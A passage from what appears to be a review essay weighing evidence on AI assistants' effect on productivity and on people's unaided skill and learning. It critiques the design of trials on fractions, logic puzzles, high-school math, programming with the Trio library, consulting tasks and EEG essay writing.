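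More software may not benefit users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The apps may be of low quality, or people may need longer to find them.

A programmer who makes three times as many commits and releases 30% more software with AI may still work as well as ever without it. Counting commits would overstate that programmer's gain even with no loss of skill. In a trial of habitual users, dependence could exaggerate the gain further by lowering their results without AI. A washout period would correct only for withdrawal, so researchers also need to measure finished work.

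### Does the gain shrink with months of use?

Caffeine's effect on endurance cyclists shrank over four weeks of daily doses. Researchers looking for similar tolerance to an AI assistant would have to follow people who use the same amount of the same tool. But outside the laboratory, people's habits, their skill with the tool and the tool itself change at once.

The best evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who estimated the gain in commits at three points after adoption. For the agents, the table includes only commits the developers made themselves.

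| Tool | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot autocomplete (2022) | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| GitHub's supervised agent | 107% | 51% | 43% |
| OpenAI Codex | 107% | 74% | 94% |
| Claude Code | 186% | 140% | 199% |

Autocomplete is the most useful case because its underlying model had no major update until November 2023, after all of these measurements. Its gain fell by about two fifths. This could be tolerance, but people also tend to experiment with a new tool and to subscribe when they are about to be busy, and either would temporarily raise early activity. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, also had a jump in activity that disappeared within weeks. Most of the decline for autocomplete happened early too. The later drop from 40% to 36% is small enough to be chance, so the gain seems to have roughly held from the third month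 to the seventh. The gain also didn't grow, which it should have if people were still learning to use the tool better.

The gain from Claude Code fell and then recovered. Among the tool's earliest users, the gain stopped falling while the tool ran on the models Opus 4 and 4.1, and it rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute the later growth mainly to better models rather than practice. A researcher who ignored the model change might have concluded that people steadily get better at using AI, even though their gain from the older models had stopped growing.

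He and colleagues, by contrast, found that output rose with the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated, and that AI users didn't clearly gain more than non-users after any of three model releases. The comparison with non-users is weak evidence that better models had no effect, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The link between output and accumulated code doesn't prove that practice helps, since productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster. In METR's 2025 trial, developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

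The average gain at He and colleagues' company was steady. Adopters produced 1.32 times as much as expected after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. But AI use grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

The steady average neither shows tolerance nor rules it out, because nobody held the amount of use constant. With a drug, needing twenty times the dose for a modest increase in effect would suggest tolerance, but here there are more ordinary explanations. Developers may have moved from quick questions to agents that use far more computing per task, and they would naturally use AI first where it helps most.

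Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that the gain at Microsoft lasted throughout their four-month study, but they cite other research in which large early gains faded within a few months. Even the longest of these studies is short compared with the time skills may take to fade. At the rate Caosun and Aral assume, only about 16% of the eventual loss of skill would occur in 30 weeks. The studies also measured people while they had access to AI. Workers' output could hold steady for years while their unaided ability declined, as long as the assistant made up the difference.

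## Experiments that take the assistant away within one session

Researchers have to take the assistant away to find out whether unaided ability has declined. Several teams did this in 2026 in randomized experiments that lasted from about 15 minutes to an hour. Some participants practiced a task with AI and others without it, and then everyone did the task unaided.

If AI had only an offset effect, the two groups would perform equally well, because neither has help during the test. If the people who practiced with AI do worse, something about using it lowered their unaided performance. In the insurance clerk's terms, the gap estimates Y(N,0) − Y(H,0) after ten minutes of AI use. This is the amount by which an on–off comparison overstates the net benefit.

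### Three experiments with fractions and reading

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid research platform. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Those randomly assigned to the AI group could use OpenAI's GPT-5 in a chat window beside the problems. The researchers had loaded it with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the correct fraction. The instructions mentioned that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. After the twelfth problem, the chat window disappeared without further warning, and both groups did three more problems on their own.

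The second experiment was a revised version of the first, with 667 people and 11 practice problems. The third, with 201 people, tested reading comprehension. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They answered five such questions with or without AI, then three unaided. In all three experiments, people could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

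The table shows the average share of the final three problems that people solved or skipped. The last column is the remainder.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | AI | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1: fractions | Control | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2: fractions, revised | AI | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 2: fractions, revised | Control | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
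| 3: reading | AI | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 3: reading | Control | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments (d = 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42). It also skipped significantly more problems in the first and third, but not in the second (p = 0.24).

Skipping probably depends partly on ability, because someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has good reason to skip when a right answer earns nothing. Liu and colleagues nonetheless treat it as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in solved problems and extra mistakes for the other half.

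### How much of the gap comes from the design

The first experiment has a serious selection problem. Liu and colleagues analyzed only people who passed an attention check and solved at least three of the 12 practice problems. This removed control participants who couldn't do fractions, but people in the AI group who couldn't do them could copy three answers and stay in. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 control participants (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

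If none of the excluded people would have solved any test problems, including them would lower the control group's average from 0.74 to 0.54 and the AI group's from 0.57 to 0.55, which would eliminate the gap. This is the extreme case, and some of those people may have failed only the attention check. But someone who solves at most two of 12 problems is unlikely to do much better on the next three, so the first experiment on its own is weak evidence of harm.

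The researchers recognized the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone did three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They lost 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared before the test, so both groups saw the screen change. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, as expected if selection had produced much of the original gap. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was still 7 points.

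The second experiment is therefore the one to rely on for fractions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes all three experiments as a harm of about 0.42 standard deviations, but that figure comes from the reading experiment alone. The harm in the largest experiment was half that size.

Even the 6 points may not all come from using AI. The instructions encouraged the AI group to use the AI, and the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. Control participants therefore probably started the test with paper on the desk and the habit of using it.

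The first test problem was also identical to one of the practice problems. Control participants had solved it a few minutes earlier, or got it wrong and seen the correct answer, whereas participants who had copied the answer had less to remember. So one third of the test partly measured memory of that problem.

The preloaded solutions have attracted criticism too. flyingpenguin's blog post *Skinner's AI* calls the assistant an "answer-vending machine" from which we can learn little about ordinary AI use. The preloading matters less for accuracy than it might seem, since current assistants can solve fraction problems without an answer key. But it spared people the effort of typing in the problem, and the setup gave them no reason to check the answer. At work, people usually have to explain what they want and deal with the consequences of any mistakes.

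The fixed pay is a bigger departure from ordinary work. Once the chat window was gone, participants gained nothing by trying hard and could finish fastest by skipping. An employee whose assistant fails an hour before a deadline has a strong reason to keep trying.

### Missed practice, shifted effort and annoyance

Suppose that the 6-point gap is real and comes from using AI. At least three things could have caused it.

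People who copied answers missed practice, which would be foregone learning. Control participants had just done 11 fraction problems by hand before the test, and adults who last added fractions at school can improve quickly over a dozen problems.

AI may also have shifted people's sense of how much effort a task should take. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an assistant finishes problems in seconds, people come to expect that speed, and the same work by hand then feels harder than it used to. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to good things, which can make economy class feel more cramped than usual after a flight in first class. The shift could reinforce itself, because asking the AI again becomes more attractive as unaided work feels harder. The researchers add that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of, which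 may make them give up sooner.

Annoyance is the simplest explanation. The researchers encouraged people to use a tool, then took it away partway through and asked them to finish without it for the same pay, so some may have lost interest. The control group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only material they had already seen.

These explanations have different implications for someone who uses AI every day. The effect of missed practice would last until the person practices. A shifted sense of effort would count as a withdrawal effect if it faded with time. Annoyance at an interruption might pass within minutes, and might not arise at all on a day that starts without AI.

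The test can't separate the three effects, because each would lower the solve rate and increase skipping. People who haven't practiced skip problems they can't do, and people who are frustrated make careless mistakes. The test came right after the assistant was removed, so it would have measured all three effects at full strength. Testing people again later would help separate them, because some should fade and others shouldn't.

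flyingpenguin argues that the result can only be withdrawal. Participants who used the AI mainly for answers had done as well as everyone else on the three easy problems at the start, so on this view their ability was intact and the later drop measures only the shock of removal. But the easy problems took one step each, while the test included problems with two and three steps. Control participants had practiced the harder ones and those who copied had not, so missed practice alone could produce the same drop.

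*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) provides a little direct evidence on effort. It reports that people trying to understand computer code used more mental effort working unaided after suddenly losing AI than working alone from the start. If the work was objectively more demanding, a shifted standard would not explain this by itself. People who had let AI explain the code may have understood less of it and had more left to work out.

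### A similar experiment with no clear harm

In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues ran an experiment on fractions with 704 adults in the United Kingdom (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). Participants did ten practice problems and then six unaided ones. During practice, one group had no AI, another had an assistant, and three had the assistant plus something meant to discourage copying.

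The assistant gave complete answers less readily than the one in the American experiments. It explained the next step by default and gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked. The researchers told the people with an assistant beforehand that they would take the test without it, and used new numbers in every test problem.

During practice, the group with the plain assistant solved 77% of the problems and the control group solved 68%. On the test, the assistant group solved 62% and the control group solved 65%. The difference on the test, 2.6 points before rounding, was not statistically significant.

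This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the confidence interval runs from 10.3 points worse with AI to 5.1 points better, which includes the 6-point loss from the second American experiment. With 137 people in the AI group and 146 in the control group, the researchers had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. The two experiments' results differ by about 3.5 points, which chance could easily produce, so they may not disagree.

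Maier and colleagues also asked people after the test how much mental effort it had taken, which bears on the shifted-effort explanation. On a nine-point scale, the group with the plain assistant averaged 7.8 and the control group 7.6. If ten minutes of AI use makes unaided work feel much harder, the gap should have been larger. However, many people hardly used the assistant, so it may have changed few people's expectations.

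### Logic puzzles with hints

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used a less familiar task and paid people for correct answers, which gave them a reason to keep trying. Participants put six objects in order using a list of logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then some could request hints for 20 minutes, and then everyone worked alone again. The hints came from a simulated AI that was always right and revealed the positions of randomly chosen objects. Each hint deducted a fraction of a point. The main measure was the number of correctly placed objects per minute.

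*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied how much help people could get with puzzles. Of the 132 people analyzed, 42 had no hints, 47 could reveal one position per puzzle, and 43 could reveal three. In the final unaided phase, the three-position group did about as well as the group without hints. The one-position group did worse, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.08).

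The researchers also report that the three-position hints widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. In the final phase, people who had started above the median placed 5.19 objects per minute and the rest placed 2.63. Among those without hints, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. But the researchers tested the gap within each group without testing whether one gap was larger than the other. With about 20 people in each half, the widening could be due to chance.

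Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, instead varied how many points people lost for taking a hint. Each hint revealed one position, and the penalty was either 0.1 or 0.18 points. The table shows the results for the 124 people they analyzed.

| Group | Average number of hints | Gain in correct objects per minute, first phase to last | Seconds per puzzle in last phase |
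|---|---|---|---|
| No hints (42 people) | none | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive hints (39) | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap hints (43) | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

The groups that used more hints improved less, as one would expect if help replaces practice. But the difference in improvement between the cheap-hint group and the group without hints was not significant by the usual standard, even in a one-sided test for harm. Final accuracy was almost the same in all groups. The clearest difference was in speed. The cheap-hint group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without hints, perhaps because they were less practiced or more careful.

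All three groups improved considerably, so on average the people with cheap hints did not lose skill they had started with. They gained less, which is foregone learning rather than deskilling.

### Whether copying answers explains the differences

Maier and colleagues suggest that their experiment found less harm because fewer people copied. Only 39% of the people with the plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer. Across the whole group, people asked for one on 18% of the problems. In the second American experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

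The figures fit this suggestion if copying does all the harm and, in the American experiment, the 61% copied every answer and the others none. If that lowered the group's average score by 6 points, copying 18% of the answers should lower the average by about 2 points, close to the 2.6 that the British experiment found. But this match is weak evidence, because the British result is also compatible with no harm and with a harm three times as large. Announcing the test and changing the numbers in it could also have reduced the gap.

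Comparisons between people who used the assistant in different ways look more impressive. The table gives the results for the second American experiment.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved on the test | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Not used | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 | +0.11 |
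| Control group | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 | +0.01 |

The researchers randomized who had the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, so comparisons between types of use can mislead. Those who had the assistant but didn't use it practiced without AI, just as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher on the test. They must have been more able or more determined in some way that three easy problems didn't reveal. Those who mostly copied may likewise have been less able or less interested from the start.

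Other studies have found the same association and share the same weakness. In the British experiment, people who asked for complete answers on 10 percentage points more of the problems had 32% lower odds of getting a test problem right. But people with little confidence in their arithmetic both asked for more answers and did worse on the test. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi and Zou, 2026) studied 250 people playing problem-solving games. Those who asked for solutions tended to do worse afterwards without AI, while those who put their thinking into words tended to do better.

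The puzzle studies show the same pattern. In the experiment on the amount of help, Wu and colleagues compared 24 heavy users of hints with people who had never asked for one and started at a similar level. The heavy users later placed 4.15 objects correctly per puzzle, compared with 4.99 for the non-users, and took 116 seconds rather than 78. Light users did no worse than the people they were matched with. In the experiment on price, time spent working alone before asking for a hint predicted improvement, while the number of hints did not. But people who work longer before asking may also be those who enjoy puzzles and learn them faster.

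To find out whether copying itself does harm, researchers have to change how much people copy. The British experiment did this in two ways. After each problem, some participants saw a short AI-written note describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it prompts people to think about their own thinking. Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for part or all of the solution.

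The notes reduced the share of problems on which people asked for the complete answer by 5 percentage points and raised test scores by 5 points. Maier and colleagues had predicted both changes, and both were significant in one-sided tests. But asking for fewer complete answers can't explain the whole gain in scores. If it did, someone who asked for every answer would score about 100 points lower than someone who asked for none, which is impossible when people who practiced without AI averaged 65%. The notes may also have made people pay more attention to the method, or luck may have inflated the gain, whose confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 11 points.

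The points scheme led people to use the assistant less often, but test scores did not improve. They were 3.5 points lower, though this could be chance. Using AI less evidently does not by itself make people learn more.

The puzzle experiments also give mixed evidence for the copying explanation. Cheaper hints led to more requests and less improvement, as it predicts. But revealing half the solution did no detectable harm, while revealing a sixth of it may have done some. If being handed the answer caused the harm, the larger hint should have done more. Wu and colleagues suggest that the small hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and some only repeated information already in the clues.

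Copying is still the most plausible reason for most of the harm in these experiments, since people who copy practice less, and practice is a well-established way to acquire a skill. But there is little randomized evidence for this, and the large differences between people who copied and people who didn't probably overstate the effect of copying.

### From minutes of exposure to years of habit

Multiplying a loss measured after 15 minutes by the number of sessions isn't a reliable way to estimate the effect of daily use. If each session removed another 6 points, the control group's 77% would fall to zero after 13 sessions. Liu and colleagues don't establish whether the effect grows or shrinks with daily use, or whether it lasts even a few hours.

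The loss also cannot be deskilling in any ordinary sense. At the rate of forgetting that Caosun and Aral assume, 15 minutes without practice would erase less than a thousandth of one percent of a skill. Missed practice can matter within minutes only for people who are still learning or relearning something. A student who copies every answer for a term misses a term of practice, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports a training study in which the gap was still there weeks later. An accountant with 20 years' experience would lose little skill in one session but could lose a good deal over several years, which no short experiment would detect.

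The shift in expected effort could also grow over time as people forget what unaided work was like, or shrink as regular users get used to switching and learn which jobs to hand over and what to do when the service is down. Someone who loses the assistant mid-task for the first time may be more disrupted than someone who has been through ten outages.

The experiments also cannot detect harm from AI use before the session. Many participants probably used AI regularly already, and random assignment would have spread them across both groups. If years of use had weakened their arithmetic, both groups would have scored lower and the gap between them would have stayed the same. An experiment could therefore find that 15 minutes with AI had no effect, even if earlier use had already weakened participants' skills a great deal.

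These results matter for trials that switch AI on and off between tasks. If losing the assistant depresses performance even briefly, work done just after it is removed is a poor baseline, even for people with no habit of using AI. A dip of a few minutes would hardly have mattered for the two-hour tasks in METR's first trial, but it could account for a good part of the apparent benefit in a trial with ten-minute tasks.

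## Trials of what people have learned after working with AI

The adults in the fraction experiments were reviewing arithmetic from school. In other trials, people try to learn something new, such as a programming library or the basics of gene editing, some with AI and some without. Everyone then takes a test without AI.

These trials mainly measure foregone learning. People can't lose a skill they have not yet acquired, so a low score is not deskilling. It is probably not mostly a withdrawal effect either, because an hour or two with an assistant is little time to form a habit, though many participants already used AI before the trial. Suppose the insurance clerk had used the assistant from her first day in the job. Part of her colleague's 10 claims a day would then come from a year of learning by doing, and these trials estimate how much of that learning she missed.

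### Better practice, worse test results

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. The students came from about 50 classes in grades nine to eleven and had four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practiced as usual, some used a GPT-4 chatbot that would give them answers, and some used a version of it that acted as a tutor. The tutor gave hints without revealing the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

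*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarizes the results. The table restates them with the control group's average set at 100.

| Group | Practice, with any AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Open chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Guided tutor | 227 | No significant difference from 100 |

If the practice and exam tests measured the same thing, the chatbot group would have an on–off gap of 65 and a net benefit of 48. A school that compared these students' work with and without the chatbot would then overvalue the chatbot by about a third. For the tutor group, the gap and the net benefit would both be about 127. The two tests differed, so these figures only illustrate how missed learning inflates the gap.

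The 17% loss is relative to the control group's score, so if that group had answered half of the exam correctly, the chatbot group would have answered 41.5% correctly. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, about the same as in the larger American fraction experiment. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

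*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger loss in a trial of 52 software engineers, in which the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz and the control group 67%. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write both programs in full. Participants took the quiz immediately afterward. The effect size was d = 0.74, but with only 26 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 1.3.

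The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors while programming and had to fix them, so they had practiced that skill.

In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, according to InfoQ (2026), a difference that was not statistically significant. The true saving was probably larger, though, because four people in the control group ran out of time before completing the second program, while everyone with AI completed it.

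Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, describes the engineers as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The control group scored higher at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers seem to learn less when they use AI on unfamiliar material. As in the fraction experiments, the loss may have been larger than it would be at work, because participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could.

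The trial also shows how hard it is to keep a control group away from AI. In two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. As in the caffeine trials, such lapses make any effect look smaller. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Trials that found no loss

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants at BCG data science problems that the firm would normally give to specialists. Most of the consultants reported no coding experience. One group first spent 20 minutes learning to use ChatGPT, while the other spent the same time learning to use resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then received two of three 90-minute tasks, which the researchers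 had chosen because GPT-4 could help with them but not solve them alone.

In a trial by Wiles and colleagues, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. They then answered technical questions on similar topics without it, and the researchers found no evidence that they did better than the control group. The researchers compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes a person stronger only while they wear it. The result fits an offset effect, since the consultants' scores without ChatGPT were not detectably lower than the control group's either.

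That result would be more reassuring if the sample were complete. The paper's abstract lists 573 consultants and its account of the trial lists 986, but only 487 submitted any work. If weaker consultants were more likely to give up when they had no AI, the remaining control group would be stronger than the AI group, which could hide something the AI group had learned. If weaker consultants were more likely to give up when they had AI, the imbalance could hide a loss of skill. The consultants with ChatGPT also became worse than the control group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, so they may not have learned when to trust it.

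A smaller trial, in which 117 people wrote essays, had a similar result. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to how much people learned or whether they could apply that learning elsewhere. Those who used ChatGPT monitored their own work less.

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped people learn. In spring 2025 they gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly assigned students to a room where they could use AI or to one where they could search the web but not use AI. Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later, 204 of the students came back, answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, again without AI.

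| Test without AI | Students who learned without AI | Students who could use AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 56.3% correct | 63.0% | 0.27 |
| About a week later | 49.5% correct | 54.6% | 0.27 |

Both differences are statistically significant. Measured in percentage points, the gain shrank by about a quarter over the week, but it stayed at 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the longer test. Students who had been allowed AI also wrote later essays that were clearer and more relevant to the question, although graders did not rate their overall quality significantly higher. Only about two thirds of the students allowed to use AI did so, so the average gain is probably smaller than the gain among those who used it.

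Part of the first gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI room were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules of the first test, perhaps because ChatGPT was already open on their computers. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain.

As with caffeine, the gain could also arise partly because regular users do worse when they go without. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so most of the control group were probably users who had to work without it for an hour. If they studied badly because they were no longer used to working from a text alone, the comparison would overstate how much AI adds to learning. Students with more AI experience should then have gained more from access. Contractor and Reyes found no such systematic pattern, which counts against this explanation, but a trial of 211 people could easily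 miss a moderate difference between subgroups.

The same problem would have had the opposite effect in Shen and Tamkin's trial. All of their participants had tried AI coding assistants before, so working without one might have hampered the control group. That would have made it learn less, but it learned more than the group with AI.

### What a later test adds

A delayed test is less affected by annoyance at losing AI and a changed sense of effort, both of which could have lowered scores in the fraction experiments. Students who arrive a week later for a session without AI have not just had it taken away, so if they still do worse than the control group, the more likely reason is that they know less.

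A later test also shows whether the control group keeps its advantage. People forget much of what they learn in one sitting. Suppose the control group scores 67% today and the AI group 50%, but both score 45% a month later. The AI group then missed only what it would have forgotten anyway. The gap could also grow, if people remember a method better when they have worked it out themselves. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came straight after the programming, so it can't show whether the gap would close or grow.

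Delayed tests have had mixed results. Besides their own result, Contractor and Reyes cite two trials with later tests, and in both, people who had used AI did better by 0.41 standard deviations. Lira and colleagues tested how well people wrote cover letters after 24 hours, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested how well they could modify code after a week. But in the training study that Knowledge at Wharton described, AI users were still behind weeks later.

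Even a gap that lasts for weeks may not be permanent. An engineer who did not learn how Trio handles errors on Monday may learn it on Thursday, when a program fails. Someone who keeps giving the same work to an assistant may never catch up, but a few hours of study could close the gap. Researchers therefore need to know what people did between the tests. At Middlebury, only 5% of the students looked up more about their topic in that time, so the second test mostly measured what they remembered from the first session.

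### Brain recordings and a change of tools

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer and ended with something like a crossover. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Eighteen people used a language model every time, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tool. In a fourth session, people from the language model group wrote without the model, and people from the no-tool group wrote with it. The four sessions took place over four months, and only 18 people completed the last one, an average of nine in each direction.

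Kosmyna and colleagues focused on connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. It was weakest in people who used a language model and strongest in those who used no tool. When people who had used the model wrote without it, they showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta ranges of brain rhythms. The researchers interpret this as under-engagement. Users of the model also had trouble quoting from their own essays.

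Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the recordings can't support this interpretation. Lower connectivity may reflect a different strategy, shifting attention or low motivation, and doesn't necessarily mean that someone is thinking less. The original researchers also counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't show how strong the connections were in either group. They ran up to 1,000 separate analyses and didn't clearly explain how they corrected for running so many. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people to reliably detect a medium-sized effect.

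The paper's evidence on memory is inconsistent. Its results section reports more accurate quotations from people who had switched away from the language model than from those who had switched to it, but its discussion section reports the reverse. People may also be unable to quote a sentence simply because the model wrote it. Those who used a search engine did not quote detectably worse than those with no tool, so outside help does not by itself seem to weaken memory for an essay.

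The fourth session also lacked the comparisons needed to interpret the crossover. People who switched away from the model were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the no-tool group had already done so three times. If the switchers did worse than the no-tool group had done on its third essay, lack of practice could fully explain the difference. A result worse than that group's first essay would suggest a withdrawal effect or some other harm from using AI. But the fourth session reused prompts that participants had already seen, which probably made the writing easier. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding a group that writes on a familiar prompt with the same tool as before. More sessions after the switch would also be needed to see whether any dip fades.

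The recordings show that brain activity differs between writing with a language model and writing alone, a result that Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* calls unsurprising. They do not measure how well anyone writes unaided. Kosmyna told the magazine that the study did not find "dumbness in the brain". The study also can't show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term.

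### Answers, guidance and the practice that remains

A common explanation for the mixed results is that AI harms learning when it gives answers but not when it gives guidance. The Turkish trial is the best evidence for this because the researchers randomly assigned students to a chatbot that gave answers or a tutor that gave hints. Only the chatbot group did worse on the exam than students without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

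The two tools also differed in that teachers had designed the tutor's hints, while the open chatbot relied only on GPT-4's own knowledge of mathematics. Knowledge at Wharton notes that ChatGPT's false information can also harm learning. Some of the chatbot group's loss may therefore come from practicing with wrong solutions, which would be less of a problem with today's models. The hints prevented the loss but did not produce a detectable gain. Students with the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, but ended up with about the same knowledge.

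Shen and Tamkin looked for a similar contrast by watching recordings of how participants used the assistant. They found six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
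| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, slightly more than the control group. If the way people used AI caused this difference, an engineer could use the assistant and still learn as much as without it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny. Those who repeatedly asked it to find errors were both the slowest and the lowest scoring, as one would expect if they were struggling anyway.

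Contractor and Reyes's data fit the explanation less well. They sorted the students who used ChatGPT by whether it had mainly explained things to them or done the work for them. Students who had it do the work wrote better essays with AI than the control group, by 0.54 standard deviations, but that advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote without AI. On the knowledge test, they still scored 0.19 standard deviations above the control group, compared with 0.29 for students who had asked for explanations. The two figures are close, and neither is statistically significant. Students who had AI do the work showed no sign of having learned less than students without AI.

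Seeing an answer can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a trial with 274 people, some of whom received ChatGPT's worked solutions to math problems. Their learning gain was 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. The worked solutions showed each step as well as the answer, while people in the comparison group had nothing to learn from when they got stuck.

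A better explanation may be that people learn less when AI takes over the activity that teaches what the test measures. The Turkish exam required students to solve problems, which the chatbot could do for them during practice. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people using AI avoided many of the errors they would otherwise have had to fix, and they did worst on questions about errors. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and mechanisms. Students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, so they may have had more practice at what the test measured. Wiles and colleagues' consultants still had to contribute at several steps of each task, which may be why they did not fall behind.

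This explanation does not account for every result. Students at Middlebury who could use AI did less of the writing themselves, yet a week later they wrote more clearly than the control group. They may have understood the topic better, or learned something about style from ChatGPT's prose. No trial has yet kept the assistant and the material the same and varied only which part of the work the assistant takes over.

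Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tended to come from trials in which AI could do the practice for the learner. Classroom practice with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, and a tutor that drew on the course text raised exam scores by 0.34. Many of these experiments tested tools built or adapted for teaching, so their average is a poor guide to what a clerk learns from an assistant meant for settling claims.

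Most people are also freer than these participants to stop as soon as the work is done. The Middlebury students spent about as long on the task with AI as without it, probably because they had little else to do in the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam scores. The losses were concentrated among students who scored high on their homework and finished it unusually quickly, which suggests that they had let AI do it. A worker with a deadline has a similar reason to take the AI's answer and move on.

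Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants spent several minutes composing a single question, rereading the instructions and rewriting their request, which may have taught them something about the task. Newer tools such as coding agents require far less of this effort. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be larger with agents, though their trial tested only a chat assistant.

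## Habitual users observed at work, in outages and in surveys

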